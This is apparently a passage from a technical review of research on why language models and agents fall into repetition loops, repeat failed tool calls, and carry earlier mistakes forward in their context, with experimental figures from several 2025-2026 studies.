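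Greedy decoding keeps repeating a piece of text even after its probability stops rising, if the text is by then more likely than any alternative. In an example from *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), the probability of a sentence about a cemetery rose almost to 1 after a few repetitions and stayed there.

The effect also depends on where the model is in the text. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, filled a prompt with up to 30 copies of a noun and measured the probability that the noun would come next. Immediately after the copies, this probability rose with more copies and levelled off at about 20 in all three models tested. When Wang added the beginning of a new sentence after the copies, the probability rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after thirty. In all 13 models tested this way, the typical word's probability fell from its peak,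 by between 14% and 73% depending on the model.

Repetition thus makes it easier for a model to continue the repeated block, but not always to return to it after other text. An agent's history lies somewhere between these cases, because tool results separate its repeated actions. Hu's and Wang's experiments both used text that the researchers wrote, so they measure how repetition in a prompt affects the model, but not what happens when the model adds the next copy itself.

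### A toy system with a critical temperature

The most ambitious attempt to describe the whole feedback loop comes from Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*. They begin with a system that has nothing to do with language. A point moves about on a plane, and at each step the system picks a move at random. Half the available moves pull the point to the left and half pull it to the right. The odds depend on m, the running average of the point's horizontal positions so far, which is negative if the point has spent more of its time on the left. The chance of picking a left-pulling move is

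P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(2m/β)).

Here β acts as a temperature, although a figure caption in the paper calls it an inverse temperature. With m = −0.5, the chance is 0.62 at β = 2 and 0.88 at β = 0.5. A past bias makes the same bias more likely in the future, and a low temperature strengthens this effect.

The bias dies out above a critical temperature and takes over below it. In a simplified version, every move puts the point at exactly −1 or +1. If the running average is m = −0.5 and the temperature is β = 2, the next position averages 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24. That is closer to zero than the running average, so the running average drifts back towards the middle. At β = 0.5, the next position averages 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76, which pulls the running average further to the left. For a small bias, the expected next position is about m/β, so the critical temperature in this version is β = 1. In the full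 system, it also depends on how far each move carries the point.

Above the critical temperature, the point visits both halves of the plane in the long run. Below it, the point ends up in either the left or the right half, depending on chance events early on. The mathematics resembles the Ising model of magnetism, in which a cooling material becomes magnetised in one of two directions. In Du and Tanaka-Ishii's simulations, the point visited both halves at temperatures of 2 and 1 but stayed in one half at 0.5.

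They then added damping, which shrank m by one part in 10,000 at every step, and the point moved freely again even at the low temperature. Such a small correction may be enough because a new position shifts an average of t earlier ones by only about 1/t, so after 10,000 steps the damping would be about as strong as the influence of each new position.

The toy system shows that feedback from an average of the past can trap a random process, but it doesn't prove that language models work this way or that they have a sharp critical temperature of their own. Its designers built the feedback in, and they call the system a qualitative model, not a derivation of how a transformer behaves. It has one history variable and weights every past position equally, whereas attention heads weight tokens selectively.

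### Loops at constant entropy

To look for similar trapping in real models, Du and Tanaka-Ishii used the correlation dimension, a measure of how many independent directions a moving system explores. It is based on C(ε), the fraction of all pairs of visited points that lie within a distance ε of each other. For small distances,

C(ε) ∝ ε^d,

and the exponent d is the correlation dimension. If the points fill a line, halving ε halves the number of close pairs, so d = 1. On a plane it leaves a quarter of them, so d = 2. A point that starts on a plane but settles into circling has d close to 1, because its later motion follows a curve.

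To compute the correlation dimension of a language model's output, each point is the list of log-probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token. When the text starts to repeat, similar lists recur and the correlation dimension falls. In one run that Du and Tanaka-Ishii show in detail, it stayed stable during normal text and dropped sharply as the run collapsed. Entropy fluctuated long before the loop, and the share of distinct word pairs fell only after the repetition was visible. The correlation dimension also detected less obvious failures, such as a passage on the philosopher Martin Heidegger that reused one sentence pattern with a single word changed each time.

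A model can loop even when the entropy of the next token does not shrink towards zero. Du and Tanaka-Ishii kept the entropy constant by adjusting the temperature at every step, and loops still appeared when they set it low enough. At 2 nats, exact loops were less common, but the correlation dimension still fell as the text went on.

A model can keep looping even when its entropy stays constant, because constant entropy doesn't determine which token is most likely or whether the alternatives lead to new content. For example, a model could endlessly choose at random among several wordings of the same idea, with the same entropy at each choice.

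One token can dominate even when entropy is fixed. With 50 candidates, the entropy is about 1 nat when one token has a probability of 0.85 and the other 49 share the rest equally. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also applied top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which would raise the leading token's probability to about 0.94 in this example. If the earlier text makes the loop's next word the leading token, the loop can continue for quite a while. The experiment shows that a loop can form without entropy falling first, but it doesn't rule out other explanations based on token probabilities.

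### Damping the stored values

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Du and Tanaka-Ishii treat the stored values as the model's counterpart to the running average in the toy system. Their intervention weakens the directions in which the values change little from one token to the next.

For each direction, the method estimates the correlation between successive values, which is near 1 if the values persist and near 0 if they vary independently. In one run, the largest correlation rose towards 1 around the start of the collapse while the second largest fell towards 0, so a single direction came to dominate. The method damps only directions with a correlation above 0.8, and it affects recent tokens more than old ones. It does not change the keys, because that would alter which tokens the heads attend to.

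In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, continued a 1,000-token text about Heidegger. A run counted as non-collapsed if its correlation dimension stayed above 8 over the next 1,000 tokens. At temperature 0.7, damping the persistent directions raised the share of non-collapsed runs from 8% to 56%. With the entropy held at 1 nat, the share rose from 5% to 33%. Damping randomly chosen directions with the same strength helped less, which is good evidence that the persistent directions matter.

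At temperature 1, damping also kept the dimension higher in 4,000-token continuations for most of 60 other texts. It helped two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which were already slightly more resistant to collapse.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii measured success by the same quantity that their theory uses to define collapse. They also had two language models grade the text, and found no significant difference in quality between damped and ordinary output. But those grades cover only non-collapsed runs at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, not the runs at 0.7, where damping made a large difference. One of the graders, GPT-5-mini, gave both kinds of text less than 3 out of 10 for adding new information, so a run can avoid collapse by this measure and still add little new information. The method requires access to a model's internal values, which users of commercial models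 don't have. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also haven't tested it broadly on conversations, programming or reasoning.

They present their geometric account as an alternative to explanations based on token probabilities. One such explanation, from Zihao Fu and colleagues, treats text as a chain in which each token depends only on the one before. Such a chain can loop, but its tenth repetition is no more likely than its second, which contradicts Xu's measurements. Xu's own account, in which every copy makes the next more probable, is harder to distinguish from the geometric one. The stored values determine the next token's probabilities, and each new token adds to the stored values, so the two accounts may describe the same process at different levels. Even the correlation dimension comes from token probabilities in these experiments. The damping might work by weakening the copying done by induction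 heads, but nobody has checked.

### Loops in long reasoning texts

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which gives repetition more room to develop. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 700 problems intended to provoke loops, such as long divisions, logic puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, looped on 62% of them. Commercial models from 2025 looped less often, with rates of about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their thinking modes. Those two didn't loop at all on ordinary competition mathematics.

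A model's internal states can start to repeat before its wording does. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by internal state and found that it began to cycle through the same groups while the sentences still differed in wording. Once verbatim repetition began, entropy dropped towards zero. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often introduce another attempt at the problem, were unusually frequent just before a loop. The comparison doesn't show that these words cause the loop, since being stuck may lead to both the retries and the loop.

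In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models looped more on harder problems and that raising the temperature largely removed the loops. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to competition problems, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it had learned from, looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of those at the easiest.

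Pipis and colleagues report that larger models in a family loop less. Duan and colleagues found no clear link with size, but their loop rates also fall as models get larger among the distilled Qwen models that both teams tested, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. In the newer Qwen3 family, their rates stay flat at around 30%.

According to Pipis and colleagues, many loops start with something the model failed to learn. Suppose a teacher model takes a useful next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the beginning with probability 0.3. If the student model trained on it can't distinguish the useful step from four others, it splits the 0.7 evenly among all five, giving each 0.14. Going back is then the most probable single action, so greedy decoding always selects it. A small transformer trained on an artificial maze-like task behaved this way and reached the goal in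 5.5% of cases, whereas guessing would have succeeded in 20%.

In this explanation, the weights cause the loop, which can form even if the history doesn't change any probabilities. In a second version of the task, all five routes were equally good, but the trained model slightly favoured some and kept favouring the same ones on later visits. Its second choice also tended to stay the same between visits. Greedy decoding never selects the second choice, so reinforcement of the model's own past actions can't be the whole explanation.

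A higher temperature breaks such loops but doesn't correct what the model failed to learn. In a version of the maze task whose training examples included some wrong turns, the model at temperature 1 needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

A model's earlier output can still make a loop harder to leave once it has begun. In real reasoning traces, Pipis and colleagues saw the model's confidence grow as it repeated itself. They reproduced this in the maze task by altering one training example in a thousand to go back and forth between the same two points. The model trained on this data behaved normally at first, but after it had gone back a few times, the probability of going back again climbed towards 1. Without the altered examples, that probability stayed roughly constant throughout the loop, so in this small model the self-reinforcement came from a few repetitive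 training examples. Ordinary text also contains some repetition. About 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia collection that Xu and colleagues used repeat the previous sentence.

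## Why an agent repeats an action it has just seen fail

Unlike a model repeating itself in free text, an agent usually gets a signal that something is wrong. When a tool call fails, the harness adds both the call and an error message to the history. The text of the call makes a repeat more likely, as repeated text generally does, while the error message should make it less likely. In an August 2026 preprint, Gumaan measured the net effect in six small models and found that the failed call became more likely in all of them. Later experiments show that the effect depends on the model and on whether it would have made the call anyway.

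### Corrective gain

Gumaan stops an agent just before a step at which it makes a mistake. Let C be the context at that point, a× the action that fails and o× the resulting error message. The corrective gain of the failure record is

G = log π(a× | C) − log π(a× | C, a×, o×),

the log-probability of the failed action before the record minus its log-probability after it. If G is positive, the record has made the action less likely, which is its purpose. If G is negative, the record has backfired. The unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72.

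To find out which part of the record causes the repetition, Gumaan keeps the failed call and replaces the error message with either a neutral reply, which acknowledges the call without mentioning the outcome, or a success message.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book room B12 for Friday, and the agent writes `book_room(room="B12", day="Friday")`. The tool rejects this because it needs a date. With invented numbers, the log-probability of writing that exact call might be:

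| What the history contains | Log-probability of the failed call |
|---|---|
| No attempt | −9.0 |
| The call and a neutral reply, "Call received" | −4.0 |
| The call and an error, "day must be a date" | −3.5 |
| The call and a success message, "Room B12 booked" | −4.2 |

The corrective gain is −9.0 − (−3.5) = −5.5 nats, so the record raised the call's probability from about 1 in 8,100 to 1 in 33. With the neutral reply, the call's log-probability is −4.0, so having the text of the call in the history accounts for 5.0 nats of the rise, and marking the call as failed adds the other 0.5.

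In this example, the call is 0.7 nats more likely after an error than after a message confirming the booking, so the error doesn't make the model less likely to repeat the call. If the model made good use of the error, the third row might be −12. The text would still add 5 nats, but the error message would subtract 8, for a corrective gain of +3.

### Tool calls and program repair

Gumaan took this measurement in two environments. The first is a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars, messages and unit conversion. Gumaan made each failing call by breaking a correct one, for instance by renaming an argument, leaving one out or writing a date in the wrong format. The second uses MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each failing program differs from a working solution by one edit, such as a reversed comparison, and the error messages come from the Python interpreter.

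The six models have 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and belong to the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. All six were tested on tool calls, and three were also tested on program repair. The average gain was negative for every model tested in each environment. On tool calls, the gain was negative in at least 90% of cases for each model.

On tool calls, the gain averaged −17.4 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token. Each token's probability therefore rose by a factor of 2.8 on average, though a probability that starts at 0.5 can at most double. Gumaan describes the factor as a change in each token's odds, but it applies to the probability. On program repair the gain averaged −73.6 nats, but whole functions are much longer than tool calls, and the gain per token was again about −1 nat.

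A rise of 17.4 nats multiplies a probability by about 36 million, but the result can still be small if the starting probability was tiny. The probability of repeating the failed call, measured among four candidate calls, is easier to interpret. It rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. Greedy decoding would reproduce the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0%.

That 19% comes almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models, which would repeat the call in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases. Qwen2.5-0.5B would repeat it in 3%. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B would never repeat it exactly, although their gains were also clearly negative.

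The correct call also became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, because it shares most of its text with the failed one. But the failed call gained about 13 nats more than the correct one, so the record moved the models towards the mistake.

### The call's text and the error message

On tool calls, the presence of the call's text accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83% of the effect. The error message accounted for the rest, also making the failed call more likely. Gumaan suggests that this is because explaining the error requires naming the tool and the argument again. On program repair, the error message helped a little. For SmolLM2-360M, it lowered the log-probability of the failed program by 0.7 nats, while the program's text raised it by 71.

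In the two models Gumaan tested, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, rewording the error message had little effect on the probability of repeating a failed call. Cutting the message to a bare error category changed the log-probability of a repeat by −0.28 nats, and adding the tool's signature and a hint about the right argument changed it by −0.20, but neither change was clearly different from zero. Quoting the failed call in the message raised the log-probability by 0.71 nats on average, though nearly all of this came from SmolLM2-135M. When the history showed the same call failing twice, the log-probability of a third attempt was 3.3 nats higher than that of a repeat after a single failure.

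To test whether any failure in the history makes a model write bad calls, Gumaan recorded a different wrong call as having failed. The original call was then 13.7 nats less likely than when its own failure was on record, so most of the effect is specific to the text of that call. This fits the copying that induction heads perform, although Gumaan did not examine the models' internals.

Gumaan concludes that the problem lies in the harness, "not in the model's grasp of error messages". The experiment supports the claim about the harness better than the claim about error messages. If a model made good use of an error message, the message would make it much less likely to repeat the call, which could cancel the copying. The measured effects were close to zero or went in the opposite direction. On tool calls, five of the six models gave the failed call a slightly higher probability after an error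 than after a report of success, though in two of the five the difference was within the margin of error. These models copied the call and also made little use of the error message.

### Mistakes the model would have made itself

Gumaan constructed the failing actions so that every model would face the same ones. If each model had supplied its own mistakes, the comparison between large and small models would also have compared hard mistakes with easy ones. But this choice limits what the results show about a working agent. With greedy decoding, the models would have made the failing call in 0% of cases before the attempt. A working agent that uses greedy decoding chose its failed call itself, so its figure starts at 100% and cannot rise.

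The follow-up, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026), tested both kinds of mistake. Eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, including the original six, played Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Connect Four and Othello. With constructed mistakes, the record again backfired on average (a gain of −1.38 nats per token). But the models differed more than before. Four of the eight clearly became more likely to repeat the move, while Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to.

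The sign reversed when the failed move was among the model's own three most likely moves. The gain was then +1.34 nats per token, and the share of exact greedy repeats fell from 66% to 32%.

Both results fit a single pattern, in which the log-probability of the failed move after the record of the failure barely depended on its log-probability before the attempt. The slope was 0.18, so two moves whose log-probabilities per token differed by 7 nats before the attempt would differ by only about 1.3 afterwards. Unlikely moves therefore became more likely, and likely moves less likely. Greedy decoding never chose moves with a prior probability below 1% before the record, but chose 22% of them after it. For moves with a prior probability above 30%, the share it chose fell from 91% to 38%.

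A neutral reply produced nearly the same slope, 0.24. When the record described the failure but left out the move, the slope was 0.75, so most of the original preference remained. Writing the move into the history flattens the preference, regardless of the message's content.

Gumaan had not planned this analysis. Part of the pattern also comes from how the gain is calculated, because the probability before the attempt is one of its two terms, and any disturbance to the context would weaken the link between those terms. But this doesn't explain why the slopes differed so much between records with and without the move.

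The same pattern may explain an uneven result in the first study. Attempts to write to a protected system file became 30 to 52 nats more likely, depending on the model, while calls with an argument of the wrong type became 0.7 to 19 nats more likely. A model asked to save a list of names in a report has little reason to write to a system file, so that call was probably very unlikely to begin with.

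In the first study, Gumaan also let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own calls on 24 office tasks. Exact repeats of an earlier failure made up 31% of its failed actions. On one task, it had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer. It put a Python expression where the tool required plain text, got an error, and wrote the same line four more times. It also wrote the line five times in runs where the harness kept the failed call out of the context, so the task and instructions were enough to produce the loop. By the frozen-state test, the loop is not history-driven collapse, although it looks like it in the transcript.

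If copying causes the backfire, the backfire should already appear in a base model, which has had no post-training. Gumaan tested this in the game study with OLMo 2, an open 1-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints. The base model's gain was −0.52 nats per token. Supervised fine-tuning changed it little, but after preference training with DPO it was −0.12, which is not clearly different from zero. So at least in this model, the effect comes from pretraining, and DPO removed most of it.

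### What changes in larger models

SmolLM2 was the only model family in the first study with several sizes. Its larger models copied less, but they made no better use of the error message. On tool calls, the contribution of the call's text fell from 21.7 nats at 135 million parameters to 16.1 at 360 million and 11.7 at 1.7 billion, while the contribution of the error message stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 nats.

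Gumaan reports but rejects an estimate that the corrective gain reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. The estimate comes from a line fitted to all six models, the largest of which has 1.7 billion parameters, and leaving out one model at a time moves it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) calculated the corrective gain for larger models as an exploratory addition to a study of tool errors. The gain averaged +0.45 nats per token in six models of 3 to 35 billion parameters and +0.52 in five models of 27 to 70 billion, though the record backfired in about 12% of cases. Five of the six models in the first group have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the average changed sign far below Gumaan's 38 billion.

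Model size may not be the reason. Many of the failed calls in this study were sensible and failed only because a connection dropped or permission was refused, so the models had likely assigned them a high probability beforehand. If the pattern in the game study holds, the gain for such calls should be positive even in small models. Separating the two explanations would require giving large models the constructed mistakes. Woo and colleagues also don't divide the gain into its two parts, so we don't know whether larger models copy less or respond more to the error.

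Experiments recorded how six models of 7 to 35 billion parameters responded when a call failed. If the fault was temporary, the right response was to repeat the call, but five of the six models did so in at most 37% of cases. Agents built on these models may therefore give up too early instead of repeating a failed call too often.

A low repeat rate doesn't prove that a model has understood the error. Qwen3-8B correctly stopped every time the tool refused access. But it never repeated a call after a temporary fault, and when the error message named the right value, it corrected only 2% of the calls.

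Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite. It repeated the call after 98% of temporary faults and corrected it in 98% of the fixable cases, so it was using the content of the error message. But when the tool refused access, it stopped in only 2% of cases. In a follow-up, it stopped more often when the history contained more failures, in 41 of 60 cases after two failed calls and 58 of 60 after three. In Gumaan's two small models, by contrast, a second failure made another repeat more likely.

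### When error messages help

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) provides the best evidence that the content of an error matters even in small models. It retested three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming problems where eight attempts had already failed. The test covered 290 such pairs of problem and model, and each method got four new attempts per pair.

The models solved 26 of the 290 in fresh attempts, with no failed program in the context. When they saw their own failed program and an instruction to fix it, they solved only 8. Adding facts from the test runs brought the number back to 26, while adding generic advice in the same layout brought it to 11. Seeing the failed program therefore lowered the number solved, and specific information about the failure made up for the loss.

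The harm may come partly from the longer prompt, which İşcan did not control for. The advantage of real facts over generic advice reversed in a small separate sample. But the main result doesn't contradict Gumaan's finding about rewording, because the two studies measure different things. A message can leave the probability of one exact wrong string unchanged and still help the model write a correct program when it doesn't repeat that string.

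Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, compared raw error output with structured feedback from a program that checks each proposed action. Woo and colleagues report that feedback naming the permitted alternatives raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50 for one model. Unlike a plain report of failure, such feedback gives the agent something else to write.

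The evidence for the strongest models comes from finished runs. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark for scientific tool use, includes an analysis of 6,617 tool errors in which weaker models tended to stay in loops of identical calls, while stronger ones got out of them. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 calls per task and reached 23% accuracy, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and reached 41%.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,403 errors by agents in web browsers and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help. On computer-use tasks, agents built on two Claude models and Kimi K2.5 recovered from 55% of their errors. An agent built on GPT-5 recovered from 33% on web tasks, though the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

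These agents corrected about half of their mistakes even though the mistakes stayed in the history, so seeing a past failure does not generally stop a strong model from recovering. The study does not compare the same steps with and without the mistakes in the history, so it can't show whether keeping them helped or hindered the agents. It also reports that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. Errors that are easy to fix would also produce this pattern, because the agent would recover from them every time.

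## How mistakes in the history lead to new mistakes

A mistake can make an agent's later work worse even if the agent never repeats it. Suppose an agent misreads one column of a spreadsheet at step 10 and a different column at step 40. The two mistakes share no text, so the second can't be a copy of the first. It may have happened by chance, because the context had become too long for the model to use well, or because the first mistake made it more likely. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a task in which every step is equally hard and every answer is easy to check.

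### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses such a task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

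A reply counts as correct if it changes the previous total by the right amount, even when that total was already wrong, so one mistake doesn't make every later reply count as wrong. For example, if the model answers 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth −64, then −4 counts as correct, although the true total is −7.

All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the study, except the two smallest with 4 billion parameters each, got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If accuracy stayed at p on every turn, the share of runs without a mistake after t turns would be p^t, which reaches one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln p. With p = 0.99, that takes 69 turns. Reaching one half in 15 turns corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95%, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy on individual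 turns did fall as the runs went on, so a small constant error rate does not fully explain the mistakes.

The fall in accuracy could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any fall between turn 1 and turn 100 is an effect of length. If the model does worse at turn 100 when more of the earlier replies are wrong, the errors are responsible, because the length is the same. They call this second effect self-conditioning.

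Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history contained no errors, and it was lower still when more of the totals in the history were wrong.

After an error-free history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But these models also became less accurate as the experimenters added errors to the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the ability to continue a pattern, which lets a model learn from examples in its prompt and which improves with size. The same ability could lead a model to continue a history full of wrong sums with more wrong sums. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it against others.

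The experimenters wrote the wrong replies themselves, but the results in *Thought Branches* suggest that a model's own errors might do more damage.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises another difficulty with the running sum, which has no environment outside the text. A wrong total is both evidence of earlier bad work and the number to which the model must add the next one. When an agent has typed a wrong total into a spreadsheet, the two are separate, so a researcher could correct either the transcript or the spreadsheet and leave the other alone.

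### Models that reason before answering

In the experiments so far, the models had to reply with the total alone. Qwen3 also has a thinking mode, in which it has been trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. With this mode on, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier totals was wrong, even when all of them were.

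Telling Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy still fell as the errors increased. This test is harder to interpret, because the models stopped reasoning after a few turns unless the history also contained reasoning for the earlier turns, so the experimenters had to generate that reasoning with a program, including the mistakes. Qwen3's thinking mode doesn't need reasoning added to the history, and its own earlier reasoning doesn't stay in the context, so the only earlier output the model can use is its past totals.

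Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for Qwen3's resistance. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the model from continuing the preceding text towards completing the task correctly, or the model may be less exposed to its earlier output because its old reasoning is no longer in the context. They also noticed that the thinking traces never referred back to earlier answers. The dictionary and all the words are still in the context, so a model that reasons has other material to work from. For models without a thinking mode, hiding the older turns had a similar benefit.

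### One mistake carried forward

A wrong number in the history can also persist without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code in capitals, add two integers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of processing the record, but still update the count. The model's actual replies went into its history, including any mistakes.

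With no lines altered, the model never lost count in 8,000 lines on each of two computers. Serval then changed one line in each of 20 runs to make the count ten too high. In every run, the model continued from the false count and was still ten too high after 16 to 20 steps. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the true count in all 20 runs, usually within one step.

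Every line after the altered one is correct under Sinha's scoring, because it adds one to the line before, but wrong under Serval's. A transcript can therefore contain many wrong answers even though the model has made no new mistake, so a count of wrong answers is poor evidence of self-conditioning. The researcher has to check each step for a new mistake.

Serval's task also shows that the effect of added text depends on what the model is doing. When a block of irrelevant text came before each record, the model lost count in every run. On one of the two computers, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had the wrong count. But the error rate for codes and sums did not clearly change. The whole prompt was only about 14% longer at step 100, so length alone is an unlikely cause. In a shorter follow-up, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block and in none when an exact reminder of the count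 followed it. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the model lost count in 19 of 20 runs. Serval could not establish which property of the blocks made the model lose count.

The model got worse at spotting duplicates as the ledger grew. Its error rate rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of the later cases were harder because a code could repeat one from 300 records earlier, which is impossible near the start of the ledger. But the model also wrongly reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 cases after it.

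Self-conditioning could explain this rise, so Serval repeated the count using only steps with no earlier error of any kind. The error rate still went up, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Eight errors is a small sample, but it suggests that a long run can deteriorate even when its history contains no mistakes.

### Wrong solutions to hard problems

A failed attempt at a hard problem leaves a whole argument in the context, whereas a running total or count leaves only a number. Most of the argument's steps may be sound. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how such attempts affect 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, code and a number puzzle.

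Each model solved the problems in a clean context, then again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt. In the second case, the model had to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and write its own solution, reusing any sound ideas. In this study, "contextual drag" means the tendency of new attempts to resemble the structure of a failed attempt in the context.

They kept only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, this left 10 of the 30 problems. Each model tried every problem 16 times. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

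| Model and task | Clean context | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5, AIME 2024 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2024 | 98.75 | 98.75 | 95.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 58.9 | 22.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 (number puzzle) | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
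| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, HMMT 2024 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 9.8 |

One wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on the AIME problems by two thirds but did not change Gemini 3 Pro's. The AIME sample has only ten problems, but scores also fell sharply on the 569 knowledge questions and the 653 puzzle problems. Cheng and colleagues tested the commercial models only on mathematics contests, where several scored close to 100%, so we don't know how these models would do on problems at the edge of their ability.

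In the last row, by contrast, a weak model did slightly better on HMMT, another mathematics contest, when its prompt included wrong drafts, perhaps because a stronger model's failed solution still contains useful steps. Correct drafts generally raised scores by a large margin, so a longer prompt alone can't explain the losses.

The instruction to check the draft explains part of the fall in GPT-OSS-20B's score on the AIME problems, from 51.9% without a draft to 17.5% with one wrong draft. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction, the model scored 41.25% with the wrong draft. On these figures, the draft alone lowered the score by about 11 points, and the request to check it lowered the score by another 24. The instruction didn't harm every model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Nemotron-32B, an open reasoning model from Nvidia, scored 49% with one wrong draft when the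 prompt asked for a check and 39% when it didn't.

### Comparing attempts as trees

A lower score doesn't show that the new attempts resemble the old ones. To measure resemblance, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24. The player is given four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to get 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.

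Every expression of this kind can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and an operation wherever two branches meet. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or relabels a node. Suppose a wrong draft is (8 − 4) × 7 − 8, which equals 20. If the next attempt is (8 − 4) × 7 + 8, which equals 36, the distance is 1, because only the last operation differs. The correct solution groups the numbers differently and is several changes away.

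For each problem, Cheng and colleagues computed the distance from the wrong draft to solutions written in a clean context and to solutions written with the draft in view. Across the models, the solutions written with the draft in view were noticeably closer to it. This might have happened because a sentence in the prompt permitted reusing sound ideas, so they deleted that sentence and reran the test. The results were much the same.

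The measurement shows that the drafts influenced more than the final answer. The models wrote new expressions structured like those in the drafts, and a check for repeated text would miss many of them. A small distance isn't an error in itself, since a correct solution can differ from a wrong one by a single sign.

### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

In another version of the test, the prompt included repeated warnings that the draft's answer was incorrect and an instruction not to copy it. On the AIME problems, this helped only one of three models, so failing to notice the mistakes may not fully explain the lower scores. GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% with or without the warnings, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 44% without them to 25% with them. Nemotron-32B rose from 68% to 77%, recovering more than half of its loss from the 84% it scored in a clean context.

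Labelling a wrong draft as wrong often helps, but Cheng and colleagues rightly conclude that it is not enough. On the Game of 24, the label raised the scores of all six models they tested this way, but none fully recovered its clean score. GPT-OSS-20B came close, rising from 42% to 74% against a clean score of 78%. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft, probably because the questions are multiple choice and the label rules out one option.

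The models could also detect the error themselves. Cheng and colleagues selected the attempts in which a model correctly said the draft was wrong before writing its own solution. In these attempts, Nemotron-32B solved 93% of the AIME problems, more than in a clean context, while GPT-OSS-20B solved only 29%, far fewer than in a clean context. The selection favours high scores, because a model that can find the flaw in a draft is more likely to be able to solve that problem, so GPT-OSS-20B's low score is more striking.

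### Refining an answer over and over

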